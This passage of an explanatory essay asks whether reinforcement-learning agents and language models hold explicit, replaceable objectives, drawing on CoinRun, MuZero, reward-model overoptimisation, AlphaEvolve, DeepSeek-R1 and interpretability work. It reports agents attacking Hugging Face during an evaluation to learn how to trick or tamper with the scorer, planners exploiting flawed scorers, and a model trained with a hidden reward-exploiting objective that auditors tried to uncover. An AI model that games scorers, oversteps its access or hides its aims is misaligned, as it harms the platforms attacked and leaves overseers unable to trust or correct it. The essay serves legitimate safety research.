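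In CoinRun, the main advantage of an explicit predictor is that the error is easier to find and repair. An engineer could show the predictor images with and without a coin, see that it responds to the wall, and replace it with a rule that gives 10 points for touching the coin. The repair's success would depend on how far the planner searched. Suppose the coin is 12 moves away, the end of the level is 60, and the discount is 0.999 per move. With the new rule, fetching the coin is worth 10 × 0.999¹², or about 9.88. An old value function that still predicts the reward at the end gives running right a value of 10 × 0.999⁶⁰, or about 9.42, so the planner fetches the coin. If the planner searches only five moves ahead, it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, and the old value function sends the agent right.

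A hand-coded reward removes the ambiguity only if the agent uses it to choose actions. Langosco and colleagues' reward function was hand-coded and correct, since it rewarded only the coin. The agent misgeneralised because it learned from the function's outputs without access to the function itself. AlphaZero, by contrast, applies its scoring rule during search, using a simulator that determines exactly when a game is won. A CoinRun planner would also need a world model that tracks the coin, and training a value-equivalent model only on the original levels would not require it to distinguish the coin from the wall beside it.

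### Planners on new levels and new tasks

Anand and colleagues compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game, then played unseen levels. The scores below are normalised for each game, and results for all 16 games are averages.

| Agent | All 16 games, new levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels |
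|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Q-learning with a five-step model | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own future hidden states | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on new levels, and extra training signals for its world model widened the gap. But standard CoinRun also puts the coin at the end of new levels, so the fall from 0.98 to 0.64 is a loss of capability and doesn't show whether MuZero would go to the coin if it were moved.

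The comparison also does not show what an explicit reward predictor contributes, because the Q-learning agent had one too. To make the agent as similar to MuZero as possible, Anand and colleagues split its estimate of each action's value into a predicted reward and the value of what follows. So the agent's weak transfer to new robot-arm tasks in Meta-World is not evidence that transfer works without a reward predictor.

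The variety of training levels mattered more than planning. MuZero's average score on new levels was 0.07 after training on 10 levels per game, 0.29 after 100, 0.50 after 500 and 0.68 with unlimited levels, although the results for 10 and 100 levels come from single runs. Varied training also helped in the simplest Meta-World test, where both agents succeeded in at least 97.5% of attempts to reach, push or pick up an object with the goal in an unfamiliar position.

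Planning can also make an agent perform worse. In the game FruitBot, MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels and Q-learning scored 0.69. Adding reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57. Anand and colleagues conclude that in games like this, MuZero's world model was poor and the model's errors accumulated during planning.

When the reward function changes, planning has a theoretical advantage, provided that the planner explores and can learn the new reward. *World Action Planner* (2026) analyses tasks that share the same dynamics but have different rewards. The error of a planner that explores and learns the dynamics shrinks roughly as 1/√K with K episodes, however many tasks there are. For an agent that imitates experts, the average loss is in some cases at least proportional to the smaller of H and H × S × C / K, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and C the number of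 tasks. In an office with 100 rooms and 50 destinations, 1,000 demonstrations could leave the imitator with a loss on the order of the whole episode, and 50,000 would lower the bound to about a tenth of that. CoinRun's training levels did not provide the information a planner would need to learn the right reward.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that agents that set their own intermediate targets have another advantage, because a separate estimator can reject unsuitable targets before the agent pursues them. This works only if the estimator generalises correctly, which is also a difficulty for reward predictors.

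### Planners that seek out their scorer's mistakes

An agent that plans can do worse than one that doesn't if its search finds situations that its model or reward predictor overrates. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this "planner overfitting", meaning that planning optimises the agent's behaviour to exploit errors in its model.

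Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in simulated robots. Their planner started from a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. At each step, it generated 256 noisy variations of the policy's next 20 actions, scored them with a reward model trained on preferences, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. A "temperature" setting controlled how strongly the average favoured the highest-scoring plans. The planner used the true simulator as its world model, so comparing it with planning on the true reward shows how much harm the learned reward model did.

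| Task and labels | Imitation policy alone | Hard search, learned scorer | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Running robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 356 | 396 |

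With the scorer trained on human labels, the robot opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the imitation policy opened it in all 10. With the synthetic labels, the arm drifted into a corner that the training data had never covered and the scorer rated highly, so the scorer's estimate of the episode rose as the true return fell. With the human labels the estimate fell too, and Bakshi and Bose think the planner was choosing plans that looked good when it made them but no longer did once it replanned. The hopping robot did worse even with the true reward, because it often fell over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon.

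There is a proven limit on how much a scorer's errors can distort a planner's predicted gain. Let σ be the spread of the scorer's errors across the proposed plans, and let s measure how far the planner moves from weighting all the plans equally. The true gain from selecting among the plans can differ from the predicted gain by at most σ × s. If the planner averages the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). For 256 plans, s is about 1.7 when the planner averages the best 64 and about 16 when it takes only the best one. With σ at 0.1, the maximum difference rises from about 0.17 to 1.6 in the scorer's units.

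On the usual held-out test, the drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels agreed with 88% of the comparisons, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. An explicit objective is easy to locate, but engineers also have to test it on the plans that the search will consider. Using half of the 500 labels for the planner's own behaviour raised the return at hard search from 504 to 834.

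The comparison with the true reward resembles the replacement test. Bakshi and Bose changed only the planner's scorer, and the robot then opened the drawer every time. This showed that the scorer was at fault, which would be much harder to establish in a single policy network. The result doesn't show that the planner could take on a new goal, because both scorers were for the same task and the proposals came from a policy trained on that task.

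Search doesn't always exploit errors in a learned scorer. In a window-opening task, search with the learned scorer did better than acting without search at every number of labels tested. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans inside a learned world model, reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a pendulum task, and attributes this to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step. Bakshi and Bose used small networks and simulated robots, and supplied the human labels themselves, which limits their evidence, but it still shows that planning with an explicit objective and a learned scorer can do worse than using no planner.

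*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that CoinRun's failure can be viewed similarly, as an agent exploiting a model of the world that was accurate only in training. But stronger search increased the drawer robot's errors, while the CoinRun agent did no explicit search and kept a habit that had always earned reward.

### Competent pursuit without a goal component

The CoinRun agent's behaviour could come from several internal designs. The agent could be a collection of reflexes, such as running right and jumping over obstacles, or a planner with a stored objective of getting as far right as possible. Both would behave the same way on ordinary levels. The permeable wall test ruled out an agent that seeks the wall, but it did not rule out either of these designs. Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues attribute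 it to their Sokoban network.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation depends only on behaviour. It compares how probable a path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of "devices", which respond to what is in front of them by fixed rules. In a test on a 20 × 20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the goal's old location came from an agent. For paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07. The researchers generated all these paths with a procedure they had written, not a trained network, so the method can recognise goal-directed behaviour without revealing what produces it.

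In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 convolutional networks with PPO to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to reach one object, and others learned a second after the first. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Nothing in training required agents to choose consistently when faced with unfamiliar pairs, yet a single score per object predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

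Brown and Young fitted these scores to behaviour and didn't look for them in the networks, so the scores may not reflect a stored ranking of goals, even though they look like one. A goal realist could take their consistency as a sign of inner values, and a reductionist could reply that they only summarise what the agents do. The order of training is more informative, because agents trained on a second object still valued features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. This is mild evidence against the idea that agents store a goal in a slot that training simply overwrites, although a slot could hold a mixture of old and new goals.

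No one could have predicted the agents' preferences from the reward function. Brown and Young's agents generalised mainly by shape. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When they then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour.

A recent case involves language models, which are single networks with no part set aside for a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same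 title, reports that agents gave this reason most often in their written reasoning, and that they wanted the information in order to trick or tamper with the scorer.

The agents were meant to solve the tasks, but they pursued the score instead. They are closer to what Turner calls a reward optimiser than his rubbish-collecting robot is. However, many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so the finding doesn't show that they would choose a passing score over a real solution when both were available. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

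Even if the finding about motive is right, it doesn't show where the motive came from. The agents might have a stored aim of scoring well, or training on scored tasks might have strengthened many separate habits of studying how scoring works. They might also have worked out the aim from their instructions during the task. Any of these could produce the same reasoning and attack. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find the part of the network responsible, change it, and check whether the agents stopped trying to exploit the scorer but kept their hacking skills.

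## Language models with an outside scorer and with trained-in goals

If developers keep a language model's objective outside the model, they don't have to search the weights for it. In some systems, the model proposes answers and a separate scorer judges them. In others, developers use the scorer only during training, when reinforcement learning adjusts the weights based on its scores, and the finished model runs without it.

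### A proposer and a scorer

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to combine a language model with an outside scorer. The language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is a second network, which developers usually train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Belrose and Pope's hospital planner has the same design.

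Tree search uses a scorer before the answer is finished. The program breaks the answer into steps, has the language model generate several possible next steps, and continues from those the scorer rates highest. The scorer can be a process reward model, which judges individual steps instead of finished answers.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step. In 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Like AlphaZero's scoring rule, the checker doesn't accept a failed attempt as a success. But it can't detect when someone has translated a problem into Lean incorrectly, and people translated the olympiad problems by hand.

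AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, improves computer programs using an evaluator written in ordinary code. A person supplies the evaluator, instructions and a starting program, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The system puts earlier programs into prompts, language models write modifications, and the evaluator scores the results. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. The ranking also takes account of features such as program length, to keep some variety among the programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the evaluator to fitness in natural selection.

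This cycle doesn't change the language models' weights. People have used AlphaEvolve to find mathematical constructions and to speed up encryption code on Google's chips, redirecting it by changing what they supplied. AlphaEvolve therefore passes the replacement test more clearly than MuZero or any of the networks without a built-in planner. The proposer can also be replaced. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

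But writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led the system towards valid solutions. An evaluator that gives 1 for a complete solution and 0 for everything else may define the goal perfectly, but it can't guide the search because all incomplete solutions score the same. So AlphaEvolve's users can replace the goal without retraining anything, but the new goal has to be in a form the search can use.

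### Training the scorer into the weights

DeepSeek used scorers only in training when it built R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero with a rule-based scorer, a program that compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran the code it had written, and checked the format of the response.

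Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and turns each answer's reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. GRPO makes this trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model by changing the weights, while AlphaZero's search makes a similar trade-off before every move.

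Older methods such as PPO also train a value model, usually about as large as the policy. GRPO does not, so R1-Zero had no learned critic even during training, and the finished model has no verifier. It fails the location test more completely than Dreamer, which keeps a reward predictor that an engineer can inspect.

The updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the additional stages that R1 itself went through. After a stage of reinforcement learning with rules, DeepSeek had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, and trained the model to imitate them, using about 800,000 examples in all. DeepSeek added a neural reward model based on preferences only after this step. Selecting the best samples therefore served the same role as search in MuZero's training.

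Guo and colleagues trusted rule-based scoring more than the learned reward model. They write that a policy may find shortcuts that exploit a reward model as training continues, so they ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable signal.

### Optimising a reward model too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly such shortcuts become a problem. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

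In both cases the gold score R rose at first and then fell. It followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's, so it measures how far the answers have moved. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α determines how fast the gold score rises, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, while the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually.

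With the hypothetical values α = 1 and β = 0.3, best-of-n would give these results:

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they had already seen.

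Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain, so the distance d can't be used to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them by proxy score instead, the curves looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak on the gold score. In this experiment, training the model on the scorer didn't make the scorer's flaws more harmful than using it only to select outputs. A larger policy didn't make them more harmful either, though one might expect a more capable model to find more of the proxy's mistakes. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

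Random error in the proxy can explain only part of the pattern. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, only half of any predicted gain is real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Since it did fall, the proxies must also have made larger or more systematic errors on the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds, as the drawer-opening robot's scorer did.

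Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, though a parabola in d fits about as well. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation, and it leaves engineers without a component to test or repair.

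The other change concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use. They took a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Those 300,000 comparisons are 500 times the smallest set, but they raise √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula fitted the smallest proxy's peak scores very well (R² = 0.992), far better than growth in proportion to √M (0.803). Plain log M did almost as well (0.990), so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n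 and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing samples. They leave actual policy training and human preferences to future work.

Their theory also suggests that the decline Gao and colleagues saw isn't inevitable. If a scorer rates each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons it has seen, it will give unfamiliar answers average ratings, so a search won't favor them. The true gain then levels off instead of falling when the information in the data runs out. Real reward models, however, give some unfamiliar answers very high scores. A hard search against an explicit objective is therefore dangerous mainly when the scorer gives confident ratings to answers it has no data on.

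The experiments by Aouad and colleagues also come close to the replacement test. They used one fixed pool of 8,192 answers for each of 128 prompts and changed only the proxy that chose among them. The proposer stayed the same, so its abilities could not suffer. But all the proxies approximated the same gold model, and a scorer with a very different goal could have chosen only from answers the language model was already likely to write.

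### Search outside the model and search written out inside it

An engineer can also move the search into the language model. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on board games written as text. Given a chess position, the model lists legal moves with a predicted chance of winning for each, and it can write out the position that follows a move. It therefore serves as policy, value function and world model. The chess values used in training came from the engine Stockfish.

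The external search uses this model inside an AlphaZero-style MCTS program, with no game engine to supply the rules. If the model's reply doesn't follow the required format, the program gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it.

| Agent | Estimated chess Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Language model, no search | 2923 |
| With 100 simulations | 2988 |
| With 500 simulations | 3131 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
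| Stockfish at its highest tested level | 3474 |

The ratings are approximate because the search agents are too slow to play under the time limits that the Stockfish ratings depend on. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points.

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained the model to write out search trees as text. The prompt states how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look, and the model writes the positions, their values and a final choice in a single reply. It built a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when the prompt asked for larger trees. In one position, the model at first rated the wrong queen move highest, then found the only winning move, a capture with the same queen, by looking one step further along its top three lines.

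These results don't show which kind of search is better for the same amount of compute, since the researchers measured the external budget in calls to the model and the internal one in tokens. They do show that an objective can steer the choice of move in two ways. In external search, code guarantees that the values affect the choice, even when the resulting move looks odd. In internal search, the model writes down values and then a move, and only its training makes the move follow from the values. Training may not do this reliably, since Leela's policy head often overrode a winning line that its middle layers had found.

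Schultz and colleagues also found that maximizing the predicted chance of winning doesn't always lead a model to finish the game. The model may rate many moves in a won position at almost 100%, and it can then shuffle its pieces without ever giving checkmate. They taught the model to finish games by also training it to name Stockfish's preferred move. The internal search data didn't include the quickest wins, so in those experiments they stopped a game once one side had a decisive advantage.

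An engineer could try to make the external agent lose by reversing the values in the search program, which also uses them to compute its move probabilities. This might work near the end of a game, but earlier the model's values would still be based on both sides trying to win. To make the internal agent lose, someone would have to retrain it or edit the values in its text as it wrote them.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores and tree search

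Guo and colleagues tried methods close to AlphaZero's before settling on R1's design, and their paper explains why these failed. Process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, had three problems. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is too slow at scale. Finally, a policy trained against such a model learns to exploit it, and retraining the scorer each time takes more resources. Guo and colleagues accept that these models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but they found that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small relative to the extra computation.

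For tree search, they prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, searched over those steps with a pre-trained value model, and then trained both models on the answers the search found. This applied AlphaZero's training loop to text. Text had far more possible continuations than chess, so they limited how far each node could expand to keep the search manageable, but this could leave the model stuck in local optima. The value model guided every step, and they found it too hard to train one precise enough for the loop to keep improving the models.

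The R1 paper gives reasons but no measurements, and it warns that its account doesn't show these methods can't work. It also says that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists. The R1 team couldn't reproduce the cycle in which search and the value model improve each other. AlphaZero's cycle depends on a rule that scores every finished game, including games that end inside the search. R1's verifier could judge a final answer in training but not a half-finished argument. Lean's checker judges each step, which probably helps explain why search works for AlphaProof.

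R1's test results suggest how much an outside scorer could still add. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 answered 79.8% of questions correctly in a single attempt. Taking the most common of many answers raised this to 86.7%. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of questions, so a perfect scorer choosing among them would add about 10 points. GPT-4o, which lacks R1's training in reasoning, rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers. R1's skill comes mostly from its trained weights, as MuZero's does in most of Hamrick's tasks, and selection afterwards adds a little.

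R1 also adjusts the amount of reasoning to the problem, unlike a search with a fixed number of simulations. On 2024 mathematics competition problems, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and over 18,000 for the hardest. Nobody programmed R1 to do this, and the Sokoban agent that walked in circles while its plan was poor had learned something similar from reward alone.

### An objective in the prompt

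R1 has no separate component that holds an objective, so whatever directs it must be in its prompt, its written reasoning, or its weights.

The prompt clearly carries part of the objective. A user can get the same weights to prove a theorem, fix a program or write a poem by changing a few words. In the earlier comparison of training conditions, goals that arrive as inputs and vary during training were the most likely to stay replaceable. A prompt plays the same role as TD-MPC2's task vector, with far more possible settings. However, the prompt passes the replacement test only for the task. R1's training rewarded correct answers on every problem, whatever the prompt said, so nothing in that training favored storing a general tendency to seek correct answers in a replaceable form.

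In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show how a model can turn a request into a more specific target. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model represented possible rhyming words. In one poem, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model planned to end the second with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

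The planned word is a movable destination, like the maze mouse's cheese, in a commercial language model that nobody had given a planner. Editing it changed behaviour in the intended direction, so it passes the steering test. But the plan covers only one line, and the aim of rhyming came from the request. Like the Sokoban agent whose path researchers edited, Claude followed the altered plan even though it served the original aim less well. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short summary of the research, also notes that the methods capture only part of the model's computation.

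### An objective in written reasoning

A model that reasons in text could store its current aim in that text, where anyone can read it. The agents in METR's August 2026 investigation gave their interest in the scorer as a reason in their written reasoning. Written reasoning could pass all three tests for short-lived goals, because an engineer can find the sentence that states a subgoal, replace it, and see whether the model's next steps change.

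Editing a model's written reasoning would show only what that text controls. Claude chose its rhyme words before it wrote the line, so a model can plan without writing the plan down. The internal chess search has the opposite weakness, since its values are visible but only training connects them to the move. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a good way to find the aims it states, but finding no others is weak evidence that it has none.

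### An objective in the weights

In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, to test whether auditors could discover it. The researchers first taught the model about flaws in the reward models that developers use in training, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. On new tests, the model also exploited flaws that it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

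A natural explanation for this is that the model had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models favour, and combined it with stored information about what they favour. A collection of separate habits explains the result less easily, because training had not reinforced the additional behaviours. If the model did learn this general tendency, its aim and its information would be at least partly separate, and teaching it a new "fact" about reward models could redirect its behaviour. This is the closest to a goal slot among the language model results here, but changing the information would leave the aim unchanged, just as editing the maze mouse's channels may have changed only its estimate of where the cheese was.

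The result is somewhat encouraging for goal realists. It is much weaker evidence about what gradient descent does on its own, because the researchers taught the information and the behaviour in separate stages and chose both so that one aim would connect them, whereas ordinary training isn't planned that way.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data. The audit shows that people can sometimes identify an objective in a single network from outside evidence and partial inspection, but the teams did not identify a component that someone could remove or rewrite. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in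 *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model for other researchers to use in such tests.

### Signals that look like value

If a language model had its own value function, researchers might hope to find it in the activations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report a small set of "value neurons" that predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. They trained a probe on the activations in one layer, discarded the inputs it relied on least, and found that fewer than 1% of the inputs were enough to keep its accuracy. They call another small set "dopamine neurons" because their activity tracks sudden changes in the chance of success while the model reasons, much as dopamine cells in the brain track surprising rewards.

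They then zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested the model on mathematics problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without the same number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

In layer 2, the same intervention hardly affected two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are related to reward, but they describe the evidence as preliminary. Some of the neurons may just have unusually large activations, and removing those could damage any long calculation while affecting short factual answers less.

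The probe's predictions are also only modestly accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two tests, while question length alone scored 0.62. The predictions may partly reflect how difficult the question is.

Setting neurons to zero shows that the model depends on them, but not that it compares possible answers by their value. A stronger test would follow the Sokoban experiments and raise or lower the value signal to see whether the model changes its approach in the expected direction. Even if the model does compare answers by value, the signal would predict success, as MuZero's value head does, and the definition of success would still have to come from somewhere else.

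Xu and colleagues used the signal to steer a model through an outside scorer. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidate next steps, a probe on the dopamine neurons scored them, and the program kept the highest-scoring one. Average accuracy on mathematics problems across three models was 72.3%, against 66.1% when the program picked among the four at random. The models therefore had information about their own progress that they weren't fully using to choose the next step. Leela's network also had information it didn't fully use on the puzzles it forgot.

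### The three tests

| System | Objective in a designated component? | Steers choices at decision time? | Replaceable while abilities survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Yes, the reward model | Yes, it picks the answer | Yes, within what the language model is likely to propose |
| AlphaProof | Yes, the Lean statement and the checker | Yes, through search | Yes, for other statements in Lean |
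| AlphaEvolve | Yes, the evaluator | Yes, it decides which programs survive | Yes, though a useful evaluator can take months |
| Chess language model, external search | Yes, value outputs | Yes, code enforces it | In part; the values assume the old goal |
| Chess language model, internal search | In part; it writes its values as text | Probably, as far as training taught it | Not without retraining or editing its text |
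| DeepSeek-R1 | Only the prompt, for the task | The prompt and the weights together | The task, yes; what training always rewarded, no |
| Anthropic's audited model | No | Yes, from somewhere in the weights | Not tested |

The entries in the last column are mostly inferences from the designs, and AlphaEvolve's is the best supported because people regularly change its evaluator.

Many systems belong in more than one row. The language models that propose programs in AlphaEvolve had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so they bring trained-in tendencies to a system whose official objective is a piece of code. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n found a scorer's mistakes by chance, among answers the original model might have written anyway. A proposer that had learned to study and exploit scorers, as Anthropic's audited model had, could deliberately look for such mistakes.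 The same evaluator might therefore be safe with one language model and unsafe with another, and an engineer who inspected only the evaluator would miss the difference.
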